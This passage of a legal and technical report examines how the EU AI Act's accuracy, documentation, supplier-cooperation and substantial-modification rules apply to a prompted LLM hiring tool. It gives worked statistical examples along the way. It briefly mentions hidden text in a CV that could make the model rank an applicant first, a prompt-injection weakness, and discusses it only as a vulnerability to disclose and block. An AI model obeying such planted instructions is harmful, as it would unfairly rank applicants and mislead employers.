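or about 2.6 percentage points. If 50 of the pairs involve an applicant over 55, and the result for them is also 90%, the margin for that group is about 8.3 points. The tool's true accuracy for older applicants could be 82% or 98%. Reducing that margin to 2.6 points would take 500 such pairs. Taking all 190 pairs from a few batches is not a cheap way to get more cases, because pairs that share applicants are not independent. Running the same 500 cases ten times doesn't help much either. It reduces the error due to the model's randomness, but the vendor still has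 only 500 vacancies.

If the vendor also used these 500 pairs to choose among 20 equally good prompts, the winner's score will be too high, because picking the top score favours lucky results. With a true accuracy of 90%, each measured score will typically be off by about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be too high by about 1.87 times that amount, or 2.5 points. The vendor would then declare 92.5% with a margin of 2.3 points, a range that just excludes the true figure. If shared mistakes give the 20 scores a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls to about 1.25 points.

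Testing the winning prompt on a second set of 500 pairs removes the inflation, so the expected score is the true 90%, but this works only once. If the vendor dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests it on the same pairs again, the vendor is now using those pairs to choose the prompt, which can inflate the score again.

The other 19 scores are also worth keeping. Thakur and colleagues point out that software for improving prompts usually keeps the best one and discards the rest, so nobody learns how much the wording mattered. If the 20 prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would put about five points between the highest and lowest scores. A gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that wording matters, and the vendor should then either stop employers from editing the prompt or test the edits they are likely to make.

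A declaration for Version B might then look like this, with invented results:

| What the vendor measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicant ranked higher | 90%, ± 2.6 points | 500 new pairs, final prompt |
| Same, for applicants over 55 | 90%, ± 8.3 points | 50 of those pairs |
| Same, across alternative prompts | 87% to 92% | 20 prompts on the 500 earlier pairs |
| Same top five when repeated | 84% of batches | 200 batches, two runs each |
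| Reasons with no false statement | 95% | 500 reasons checked against CVs |

The duty to disclose circumstances that affect expected accuracy probably requires the third and fourth rows. The prompt and the order of the CVs are such circumstances if the vendor knows that its tool's accuracy depends on them.

### Why the model maker's scores are not enough

Article 15 applies to the high-risk system, which here includes the prompt, the batches of 20, the method of merging lists and the software that reads the output. A small vendor can use the benchmark scores that model makers publish to decide which models to try, but those scores describe the model, not the system whose accuracy the vendor must declare. Buscemi and colleagues' checks for assessors also treat the model and the final product as separate targets.

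A benchmark also compares models on a common task, usually with a prompt chosen by whoever ran it. The vendor needs to know how well one product ranks applicants for the jobs its customers advertise. Even identical outputs can mean different things once a model is inside a tool. *Can AI Judge You?* looked for the score out of 100 that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and found cut-offs ranging from 53 to 73. A vendor that replaced one model with another that had better benchmark results, but kept a cut-off of 60, could change who gets shortlisted without meaning to. (Whether such a replacement calls for a new conformity assessment is a separate matter.)

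If a model has excellent benchmark results on hundreds of tasks, it is reasonable to predict that it will be good at ranking CVs too, and the prediction will often be right. But GPT-5.4 was a strong general model and still answered "yes" to almost every contract question. Only a test of that model with that prompt revealed the problem.

### "Accuracy" or "appropriate performance"

Hacker and colleagues want Article 15 to require "appropriate performance", measured with metrics that suit the context, instead of an appropriate level of accuracy. They would change Annex IV in the same way. They argue that accuracy misleads when the event of interest is rare, or when some errors are much worse than others. If fewer than 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a system that never detects fraud is more than 99% accurate. In lending, accuracy does not measure discrimination. A translation can have most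 of its words right and still be incoherent. This last example is the closest to Version B's reasons.

One objection is that the change would make an already vague duty vaguer. The word "accuracy" at least suggests that the provider must report how often its system is right, whereas "performance" might include speed, savings or customer satisfaction. A vendor could declare that recruiters accepted 95% of its shortlists, which would be little evidence that the shortlists were good if the recruiters usually accept whatever they see. An authority would then have to show that this metric was inappropriate before it could object to the result.

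The objection is weaker than it looks, because providers already choose their own metrics. Under Annex IV they must justify that choice, and presumably they still would have to. The Act doesn't define accuracy, but Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so speed would count only if it were part of that purpose. The Commission's request to the standards bodies already gives accuracy nearly the same meaning, so the new wording would change less than either side implies.

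The change would still be a small improvement for prompted tools, because it would be harder to argue that false reasons fall outside the duty. It would not settle which of two good applicants is stronger, or how many prompts a vendor should try. The Omnibus kept the word "accuracy", so vendors preparing for December 2027 must declare a level of accuracy, but they may include the share of false reasons in that declaration.

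## Technical documentation when another firm built the model

The technical documentation is a single file that includes the vendor's accuracy figures, the tests behind them and its account of the data. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up this file before the sale and keep it up to date. The file must also give the authorities enough information to check that the system complies.

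Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Point 2(a) allows for the use of other firms' models by requiring providers to describe any "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how they used, integrated or modified them. But the points that follow also require the reasoning behind the design and the history of the data, which are hard to give for a model that another firm designed and trained. The Omnibus left the annex unchanged, and the simplified form for smaller firms doesn't give a provider information it lacks.

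### What each vendor can write

Both vendors can describe the development steps. The vendor of Version A explains how it turned applications into numbers and trained the classifier. The vendor of Version B names the model and its version, attaches the prompt template, and records the settings, the batch size, the method of merging lists and the 20 prompts it tried. Another engineer could probably rebuild Version B from these descriptions more easily than Version A, if the model's maker still offered the same model.

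Point 2(b) is harder. It covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the provider optimised the system for, and how much the various parameters matter. Version A's vendor can write that training minimised disagreement with the employer's past decisions. If the classifier simply adds up weighted features, the vendor can also list the weights.

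Version B's vendor made real design choices too, and can explain them. It might say that it chose batches of 20 to limit costs, or that it picked the prompt that agreed best with its labelled cases. But the model's maker optimised the model for something else, first for predicting text and then for giving useful answers, and only the maker knows the details. The relevance of the parameters may be beyond anyone. The vendor can explain what the temperature setting does, but nobody can currently say what most of the model's billions of parameters contribute to an applicant's rank. (If Version A were a large neural network, its vendor would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale.)

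Point 2(d) requires datasheets on the training data "where relevant", covering the data's origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning. Version A's vendor has all this in its own records. Whether Version B's vendor must cover the maker's data depends on the disputed reading of Article 10. If it doesn't have to, the vendor can write that the item does not apply, and the file will be formally complete without describing the text the model learned from. If it does, the vendor must get the information from the maker, and some of that information may not exist. For example, the maker probably doesn't know how much of its web text came from people over 55.

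The file must also state the computing resources used for training. Version B's vendor doesn't know what resources were used to train the general-purpose model, but this gap hardly matters to applicants.

Testing is the part that Version B's vendor can document best. Point 2(g) requires the test procedures and data, the metrics, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The vendor can produce all of this by running its own tool.

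Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The vendor can describe the screen on which a recruiter sees each CV next to its rank and can change the order. It can also test whether the recruiter's review works. Suppose it moves an applicant who lacks a required licence into the top five in each of 50 test batches, and recruiters notice only 20 times. The vendor should then record in the file that the review missed 60% of such errors. The vendor can't reliably explain why the tool ranked a particular person fourteenth. Version B's written reasons may not reflect the real cause, and the model's maker can't generally supply a better explanation.

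### What the model's maker must disclose

Article 53 requires the maker to keep two sets of information. The fuller set, listed in *Annex XI*, is for authorities that request it. It includes the key design choices, what the maker optimised the model for, how it selected the data, and its methods of detecting bias. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum for downstream providers. This set mostly covers what an engineer needs to connect the model to a product, such as input formats, size limits and acceptable uses, but also includes some information on the type, origin and curation of the data.

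The EU's Code of Practice, which makers may sign to help demonstrate compliance, turns both lists into a single form. The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each item:

| Subject | For downstream providers | For authorities on request |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Type of architecture, range of model size | Also the training process, its target and the reasons for key choices |
| Origin of data | Broad categories, such as web crawling or user data | Also how the maker obtained, selected and annotated the data |
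| Content of data | Text, images, audio or video | Also amount, subject areas, regions and languages |
| Cleaning of data | General description | The same |
| Bias in data | Nothing | Methods used to address it, if any |
| Evaluation results | Nothing | Nothing |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. The form's recommended length for the answer on measures against bias is 200 words, so a vendor that saw every answer still could not write a datasheet like Version A's. The form's sample answer on training describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then learns from human preferences. That description would fit many chat models, and the vendor would learn almost nothing from it about how this one ranks applicants.

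The lack of evaluation results is more serious. Article 53 expressly requires the maker's own documentation to include them, and Annex XI requires more detail for models with systemic risk, but Annex XII doesn't require the maker to pass any results on. For example, the vendor of Version B would want to know if the maker had found that its model favours the first document in a list.

Annex XII is only a minimum, because Article 53 also requires makers to give downstream providers the information they need to meet their own obligations. Signatories to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to answer requests for further information needed for this purpose, normally within 14 days, though they may protect trade secrets. The vendor therefore has good reason to ask specific questions, such as whether the maker has tested the model on CVs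 and with what results.

Authorities can also obtain the fuller documentation to assess a high-risk system that another firm built on the model. An inspector may therefore know more about Version B's model than the vendor who has to show that the tool complies.

The maker's public summary of training content supplies little of this missing information. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, broke the official template into 242 questions for grading such summaries. The template's main headings group data by source: public data sets, private data sets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. This can help a publisher learn whether a maker used its site, but it doesn't show how well the data represent job applicants. A high grade wouldn't show that a summary is accurate either, because the framework for now treats the facts as correct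 unless the summary contains discrepancies.

### The duties to cooperate and to agree in writing

Two further duties could give a vendor more than the standard form. They are easy to confuse, but they apply to different suppliers.

Article 25(2) covers the original provider of a *system* that someone else turns into a high-risk system, substantially modifies or sells under a new name. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires that provider to help the new one with technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant. An employer that turned a general assistant into a ranking tool could ask the assistant's maker for this help. But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the assistant into a high-risk system, even if the employer ignores this. The same exclusion also keeps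 the assistant itself out of the high-risk class.

Article 25(4), which requires the written agreement, covers the supplier of a *model* or other component, so it is the relevant rule for Version B. Both the vendor and the maker must agree, so a small vendor may itself be in breach if the maker refuses to discuss anything beyond its standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help such a vendor but wouldn't oblige the maker to accept them.

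MLex reported in April 2026, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The regulation that the European Union adopted in July made both changes, adding "AI model" to Article 25(4) and making breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. However, the detailed list of documentation, failure modes and test access is in Article 25(2), which applies to systems, so the vendor of Version B and the model's maker have to work out their own list.

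They also have no legal deadline for doing so before 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed both Article 25 and the technical requirements for hiring tools. Until then, a vendor preparing its file can rely on Article 53, which already applies, and on whatever it can negotiate.

### Open models

Article 53(2) excuses the makers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk from preparing the Annex XI and XII information, but Article 25(4) still requires them to have a written agreement with the vendor. They therefore don't have to give the vendor a basic description of the model, yet must agree in writing to provide everything the vendor needs for full compliance. It is hard to see how this would work if the vendor downloaded the model without the maker's knowledge.

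An open model may still make the technical documentation easier to write, even though the vendor gets less paperwork from the model's maker. The vendor can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and it can find out more for itself by recording everything that happens on its own servers and examining or altering the model's internal calculations.

### What CERRE proposes that suppliers share

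Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what the written agreement could contain. The CERRE paper lists categories of information for several of the high-risk requirements, including these:

- For Article 10, the type and general content of the supplier's data, its quality checks and bias corrections, and, where available, records of composition, known gaps and the results of bias assessments.
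- For Article 12, whether the supplier's service generates logs, and access to the relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring.
- For Article 15, average performance, how it varies between inputs and contexts, what might make it worse, how the supplier tested it, and any vulnerabilities, safeguards and updates.

This would give Version B's vendor much of what the standard form leaves out, particularly on performance and bias. Schnurr presents the categories as a basis for discussion. He leaves Article 11, transparency to deployers and human oversight for later work.

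Schnurr proposes that the way suppliers share information should depend on how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general facts and share more sensitive or specific ones under confidentiality agreements. The most sensitive information would go to an authority, or to a trusted third party that could verify it without passing it on. Suppliers would announce changes unprompted, and providers could ask questions when a problem arose. He acknowledges that sending information to an authority instead of the provider needs further guidance, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the provider.

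Many vendors also access a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's maker. Schnurr proposes that these vendors use their existing contracts to request information from the cloud company, which would in turn request it from the maker. This is more practical than expecting a vendor to find and sign a contract with every supplier, some of which it may not know about. But the Act specifies little about what the maker owes the cloud company, so the vendor's rights could depend on a contract it has never seen.

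Schnurr would limit requests to information needed for a specific legal obligation, and allow wider requests when a component has more influence on the system's risks. Under this approach, Version B's vendor could request a lot of information from the model's maker but very little from the supplier of its calendar software.

His proposal to let suppliers exclude high-risk uses is more doubtful. A supplier could avoid the duties under Article 25(4) by excluding those uses in its terms, unless it had marketed the model for them or knowingly accepted them. The argument for this is that a supplier shouldn't take on high-risk duties because of a customer it knows nothing about. But Article 25(2) contains such an exclusion explicitly and Article 25(4) does not, which suggests the legislators didn't intend one there. If the leading model suppliers all excluded high-risk uses, vendors of hiring tools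 would have to use other models or do without the suppliers' help.

### Logs held behind an API

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Version A runs on computers that the vendor or employer controls, so it can record every step. Version B's vendor can record the prompt it sent, the documents it retrieved, the model name it requested, the answer and the time. It can't record what happens on the model maker's side of the connection.

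Suppose an applicant complains in June about a ranking from March. The vendor's log shows that her CV was in the batch and that the model's answer left her out. The model may have missed her CV, or the maker's safety filter may have removed part of it because she described her work with victims of violence. Only the maker's logs could show which, and the maker may have deleted them by June.

Schnurr points out that a provider using an API typically has no access to the supplier's logs. Article 19 of the Act partly allows for this by requiring providers to keep automatically generated logs only to the extent that they control them. That protects the vendor from a duty it can't carry out, but doesn't help anyone investigate the complaint. The written agreement should therefore state what the maker records, how long it keeps the records and when the vendor can see them. An identifier for each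 request, stored by both firms, would let them find the right entry. Longer storage increases the privacy risk to applicants, because the maker's logs may contain their CVs.

### How developers document models in practice

There are no completed high-risk files to study yet, so the evidence comes from what developers publish voluntarily. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million description pages, or "cards", on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and data sets. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, contained a relevant mention of the Act. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or short paragraph long. Some owners asserted that they complied, and others said that users were responsible for compliance. The researchers concluded that such statements focus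 on who is responsible rather than on how to comply.

The tiny percentage is weak evidence that developers are breaking the law. Many cards describe small projects with few or no duties under the Act, the search missed cards that contain the required information without naming the Act, and the researchers excluded non-English cards. The content of the statements is more informative than the percentage. A vendor that found one of these cards while choosing a model would learn whether the maker accepted or refused responsibility, which would not help with point 2(b) or 2(d).

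Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also summarise studies of what data set and model cards contain. One examined 11,682 popular data sets and found that 3.47% of the cards described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Another scored 100 model cards against Annex IV. The cards usually gave technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. Annex IV is a demanding standard for a model card, since it applies to finished high-risk systems, but the pattern matters for Version B because its vendor can find out the model's architecture fairly easily but has much more trouble finding out how the model fails.

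### Secrecy and the builder's need to know

A model's maker has good reasons to withhold some information from customers. Its choice of data and training methods may be its main advantage over competitors, and some of its customers may be competitors. A description of an unpatched vulnerability could help an attacker, and information sent to thousands of vendors won't stay secret for long.

The Act protects trade secrets unevenly. Article 53 expressly protects them when makers inform downstream providers. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 of that article but doesn't mention paragraph 4, which covers the written agreement. This may be a drafting slip, because paragraph 3 doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The protection for written agreements appears in Recital 88, which says suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or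 trade secrets". A recital can guide a court's interpretation but can't override an article, so a vendor could argue that its need for full compliance takes priority over protecting the supplier's trade secrets. Most courts would probably try to accommodate both.

The model's maker could usually answer the vendor's most urgent questions without revealing its most valuable secrets. To test Version B well, the vendor needs to know how the model is known to fail, how it did on relevant bias tests, when it will change, and how the maker's filters affect a CV. It doesn't need to know how the training data was put together, which would be a poor guide to how the finished model treats applicants. Performance results can be commercially sensitive, as Schnurr notes, but a confidentiality agreement should usually be enough to protect them.

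Vulnerabilities are more difficult to disclose. If hidden text in a CV can make the model rank that applicant first, the vendor needs to know before applicants find out, with enough detail to block the trick. The model's maker could tell affected vendors privately and publish the details after the flaw is fixed. Giving the details only to an authority would keep them more secure, but the vendor would be selling a tool with a weakness it can't test for.

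### Would a complete file show that the system is safe?

If the maker gave Version B's vendor all of its records, the vendor could complete nearly every item in Annex IV, except the relevance of the parameters and a reliable explanation of individual rankings. The file would be much longer, but the best evidence about applicants would still be the test results, which the vendor could have produced without those records.

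Complete documentation doesn't guarantee that Version A is safe either, since its vendor could accurately document 20,000 prejudiced decisions. But a careful reader could find the prejudice in that file, whereas the maker's complete records wouldn't show how Version B treats applicants.

The best reason to ask the maker for more information is that its records can improve the vendor's tests. If the maker disclosed that it had trained the model to rate CVs using examples from a single country, the vendor would know to test it on CVs from other countries. Otherwise, the vendor might not think to do so until an employer complained.

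The file is also useful after something has gone wrong. If a vendor has claimed in a signed report that its tool treats older applicants equally, an authority can check the claim by running new CVs through the same version. To do this, the authority needs the exact prompt, settings, test method and model version, which the vendor can record. It also needs the model's maker to keep that version running.

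## When a new prompt, document store or model version makes a new system

A conformity assessment covers one version of a system, but vendors often change their products. When the vendor of Version B edits its prompt, or a developer retires the model that Version B runs on, someone has to decide whether the result is still the tool the vendor assessed. If it isn't, the tool needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change may become its provider.

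### The definition and its origins in product law

Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

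The idea comes from EU product safety law, and Schnurr traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules. The Blue Guide treats a changed product as new if its performance, purpose or type differs from the original in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard is different or the risk is higher. Doubling a saw's speed would probably make it a new machine, but replacing its blade with an identical one would not. Manufacturers can treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance.

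The AI Act's definition refers to an effect on compliance, not to higher risk. Under a literal reading, a new prompt that raised Version B's accuracy from 90% to 93% would have affected its compliance with Article 15. Requiring a new assessment just because accuracy improved would be perverse, so the definition is better read as covering changes that could leave a requirement unmet.

Recital 128 of the AI Act is worded more broadly than Article 3(23). It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under that wording, almost any prompt edit would require a new assessment, because nobody can be sure of its effect without testing it. But Article 3(23), which is binding, requires an actual effect. The vendor can therefore test an edit before release and reassess the tool only if the results show a problem or leave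 a serious one possible.

### The allowance for planned changes

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. Under the same paragraph, changes to a system that continues to learn after the sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4.

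Version B doesn't obviously qualify for this allowance. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, but Version B usually changes because a person edits something. A variant that automatically added each new hiring decision to its prompt as a worked example might qualify, even though its parameters stayed fixed.

Article 3(23) excludes foreseen or planned changes for every system, not only learning systems, which is a strong reason to think that such changes do not require a new assessment. One could object that this makes the special allowance for learning systems unnecessary, but the allowance would still confirm that a provider can plan for changes that no person will individually approve.

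It is less clear how specific the plan must be. Every vendor of a prompted tool foresees replacing the model eventually, so if saying this in the plan were enough, the largest change to the tool would never need a new assessment. Schnurr argues that changes to a learning system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The same condition makes sense for Version B, because a provider that has foreseen a change but not examined its possible effects has done little to show that the changed tool would comply.

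### Why changes to a prompted tool are harder to notice

Everyone involved knows when Version A has been retrained, because someone has to collect newly labelled applications, run the training and install a new file of parameters. The vendor still has the old file, so it can compare both versions on the same test applications. This doesn't settle whether the retraining is a substantial modification. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department regularly retrains a tool on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.

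With Version B, editing the prompt takes a minute, the employer may add a document without telling the vendor, and the maker can replace the model without either of them doing anything. Makers often offer a model under both a dated name, for one fixed version, and a general name, for whichever version is current. If the vendor's software requests the general name, the model used to assess applicants may change from one day to the next.

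Schnurr finds that the Act does not directly require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and that it contains little about how firms should notify each other of changes.

### Five changes to Version B

The Commission said in December 2025 that it would develop several sets of AI Act guidelines during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*). One set was to cover substantial modification, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

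Schnurr proposes that the guidelines treat a change as likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create new or greater risks, or if it significantly alters performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. He also sorts changes into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards (such as filters), and the organisation (such as who reviews the output). A change in any layer can be substantial.

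A *reworded prompt* belongs to the system layer. Schnurr mentions revised prompts that unlock new capabilities, but a revised prompt can affect compliance without unlocking any. If the vendor asks for a numbered list instead of a table, and tests show the same rankings, the edit is routine. But with even a short addition, such as "prefer candidates with unbroken employment", the tool may rank parents returning to work lower, and the vendor's earlier bias test results no longer apply.

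A *lower shortlist cut-off* changes neither the model nor the prompt. In Schnurr's version, an HR department lowers the cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides. Suppose an employer using Version B starts to shortlist eight of every 20 applicants instead of five. The tool rejects fewer people, but recruiters have 60% more CVs to check and may check each one less carefully. Since the vendor provided the setting, it presumably foresaw that employers would use it. If the vendor tested shortlists of three to ten and its software accepts no other number, the change is planned. If it set no limits, it is unlikely to have assessed every setting an employer could choose, such as a shortlist of one.

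Most vendors would plan for changes to the document store, because the main reason to have one is that it is easy to update. Replacing last year's interview guidelines with this year's will usually be routine, but adding a new kind of document is different. In Schnurr's main example, a retailer has a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer adds performance reviews and attendance records so that the tool can also assess staff for promotion, and then adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the first assessment.

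An *added tool* is the clearest case if it gives the model new information about applicants. With web search, Version B could find an applicant's photographs, religion or old political posts, or confuse her with someone of the same name. The vendor's earlier tests covered none of this. A calendar tool that books interviews after a recruiter approves the shortlist is less likely to count, provided it can't alter the ranking.

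A *model swap by the supplier* can change the accuracy, bias and written reasons together, because the model performs most of the system's tasks in Version B. The swap resembles the recital's example of a new software architecture. Without a plan, it would probably be a substantial modification unless tests showed otherwise. Schnurr likewise finds that this depends on whether the update was foreseen in the first assessment.

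Replacing a model with a better one doesn't necessarily improve the tool that uses it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimates to set its alarm thresholds. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may work less well although nobody has altered them. Version B's prompt and merging method could also work less well with a new model, because the vendor tuned them to the old one.

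A change can also be substantial because it alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr would presume a substantial change when the purpose moves from one listed use to another, but finds it uncertain when the purpose expands within a single use, for example from shop jobs to every job the company advertises. If the vendor assessed Version B only for shop jobs and rewrites its manual to cover engineers, the change seems to meet the wording of Article 3(23), which sets no minimum size for a change of purpose. An employer that only pastes in an engineering vacancy has used the tool outside its intended purpose, but has not clearly changed the system.

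The nearest official guidance concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, whose definition of substantial modification has the same structure. The European Commission published the final version of the guidance on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that assessing a software update involves checking whether it creates new routes or scenarios for an attack. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says even a security update may be a substantial modification. The same reasoning would apply if Version B's vendor edited the prompt to make the model ignore hidden instructions in CVs. The edit might be necessary, but it could change how the tool ranks honest applicants.

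### A credit chatbot whose weights stay the same

Paul and Nandy describe a chatbot that uses retrieved documents to advise on creditworthiness, a high-risk use. Three weeks after its conformity assessment, the organisation rebuilds the document index. The chatbot's hallucination rate on questions about its subject then rises from 4% to 9%. Paul and Nandy claim that Article 43 does not require a reassessment, because only the documents have changed and the model's weights are the same.

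The legal test doesn't depend on whether the model's weights change. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the AI system, and the document index is part of that system. The recital's example, a new operating system, also leaves the weights unchanged. The test depends on whether the organisation planned the rebuild and whether the rebuild affected compliance. If the organisation had declared an error rate of about 4%, a rate of 9% would be strong evidence that the rebuild affected compliance. An unplanned rebuild with this result would very probably be a substantial modification.

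If the organisation had planned monthly rebuilds, it could argue that it foresaw the change. But it presumably did not plan for twice as many errors, so the argument works only if a provider can plan a change without setting any limit on its effects. The organisation would have to deal with the errors even if there had been no substantial modification, because Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle.

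Paul and Nandy's practical warning is sound. An organisation that monitors only the weights will not notice the problem, and one that checks too few answers may miss it as well. If staff checked 200 answers before the rebuild and 200 afterwards, they would expect to find 8 errors and then 18, which is only just enough to distinguish the rise from chance. (The paper also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, which is out of date since the Omnibus.)

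### Who has to carry out the new assessment

If the vendor makes a substantial modification, it remains the provider and reassesses its own tool. Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer or other third party that makes one becomes the provider if the system is still high-risk. An employer that rewrote Version B's template to prefer unbroken employment could therefore take on all the vendor's duties for its own copy. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that copy, but it would normally have to help the employer with documentation and testing.

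Some vendors give employers a text box for extra instructions. The vendor has foreseen that employers will write something, but it can't have tested everything they might write. A menu of tested criteria would protect both firms better, because the employer could adapt the tool without accidentally becoming its provider.

Article 25(1)(b) is hardest to apply when the model's maker, a third party, replaces the model and so alters every product that uses it. It is more sensible to say that the maker changed a model and the vendor changed its system by accepting the new version, because a very literal reading could make the maker the provider of thousands of high-risk systems it doesn't know about. That reasoning works well if the vendor chose to upgrade, but it is strained if the maker replaced the model overnight. Even then, a vendor that requested the model by its general name, rather than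 a specific version, had in a sense agreed to the change in advance.

### The separate test for a modified model

A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new *model*, with the lighter duties of Article 53. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

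A common approximation for the computation needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose a maker trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a third of this is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. If the vendor of Version B fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, or about 50,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each, it uses about $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is 50,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the vendor would need 5 trillion tokens.

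If the vendor can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{25}$ operations. For other models, it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. If the model in the example falls in the second group, the fixed threshold is about 63 times lower than the one based on the real figure, so a vendor is worse off for not knowing how much computation the maker used. The vendor's fine-tuning still uses almost 800 times less computation than the fixed threshold.

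The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and that its approach may change, but it does not appear to have revised the threshold as of early December 2026. A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. It has further duties if the model has systemic risk. A vendor that fine-tunes through the maker's API may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor.

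The computation test does not determine whether a high-risk system has changed substantially. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and Version B could learn an employer's preference for young men from far fewer than 50,000 applications. The vendor could use one 50,000th of the computation that would make it a model provider and still have to reassess its hiring tool.

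In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out that the compute threshold may miss changes that use little computation but greatly change a model's risks. They also report a classification by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who treat fine-tuning as a substantial change to a model and other changes as likely to be insubstantial, especially if they don't alter the model's risk profile or purpose. One of Endal and colleagues' cases is an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 with its own prompts and retrieval, and that has excluded high-risk uses. They conclude that the company is not a model provider. A hiring vendor that made the same kinds of change couldn't rely on this conclusion, because its product is high-risk and a new prompt or document store can affect the product's compliance without making a new model.

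### What a change plan would contain

The vendor of Version B can avoid many reassessments by including a change plan in its first assessment, as medical device makers in the United States already can. The plan needs an exact record of the assessed version: the prompt, the settings, the documents in the store, the software that merges the lists, and the dated name of the model. Requesting the model by its dated name "pins" the version, so the model's maker can't replace it unnoticed. But model makers retire old versions, so the vendor should also use the written agreement to secure enough notice to test a successor while the old model is still running.

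The plan then sets out which changes the vendor expects, how it will test them, and which results would trigger a new assessment. With invented limits, it might look like this:

| Planned change | Test before release | Vendor reassesses if |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt wording | 2,000 pairs of applicants, plus a matched-pair test for bias | Accuracy could have fallen by over 3 points, or the gap between men and women exceeds 2 points |
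| Different shortlist length | Three to ten places, tested in advance | An employer needs a length outside that range |
| Updated documents | Searches for 50 typical vacancies, and 500 written reasons | Over 8% of reasons contain a false statement, or the documents are of a new kind |
| New model version | All of these tests, on both models | Any limit is exceeded |

The plan does not cover new tools, so the vendor would have to consider whether adding one was a substantial change.

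The vendor should require evidence that the tool is still good enough, not just a lack of evidence that it is worse. Suppose the assessed version ranks the stronger applicant higher in 450 of 500 pairs and the new version does so in 445, having corrected 17 mistakes and made 22 new ones. Its accuracy is one percentage point lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so it doesn't exclude a fall of over 3 points. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.2. This excludes a fall of over 3 points, so the new version passes.

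Each new version should be compared with the version that was originally assessed, not with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise six edits could each lower accuracy by one point and pass, leaving the tool six points less accurate. The European Parliament's 2023 wording, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final Act dropped the reference to a series. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he notes the extra burden. The Act offers some support for comparing against the assessed version, since under Article 3(23) whether a change was planned depends on the initial assessment.

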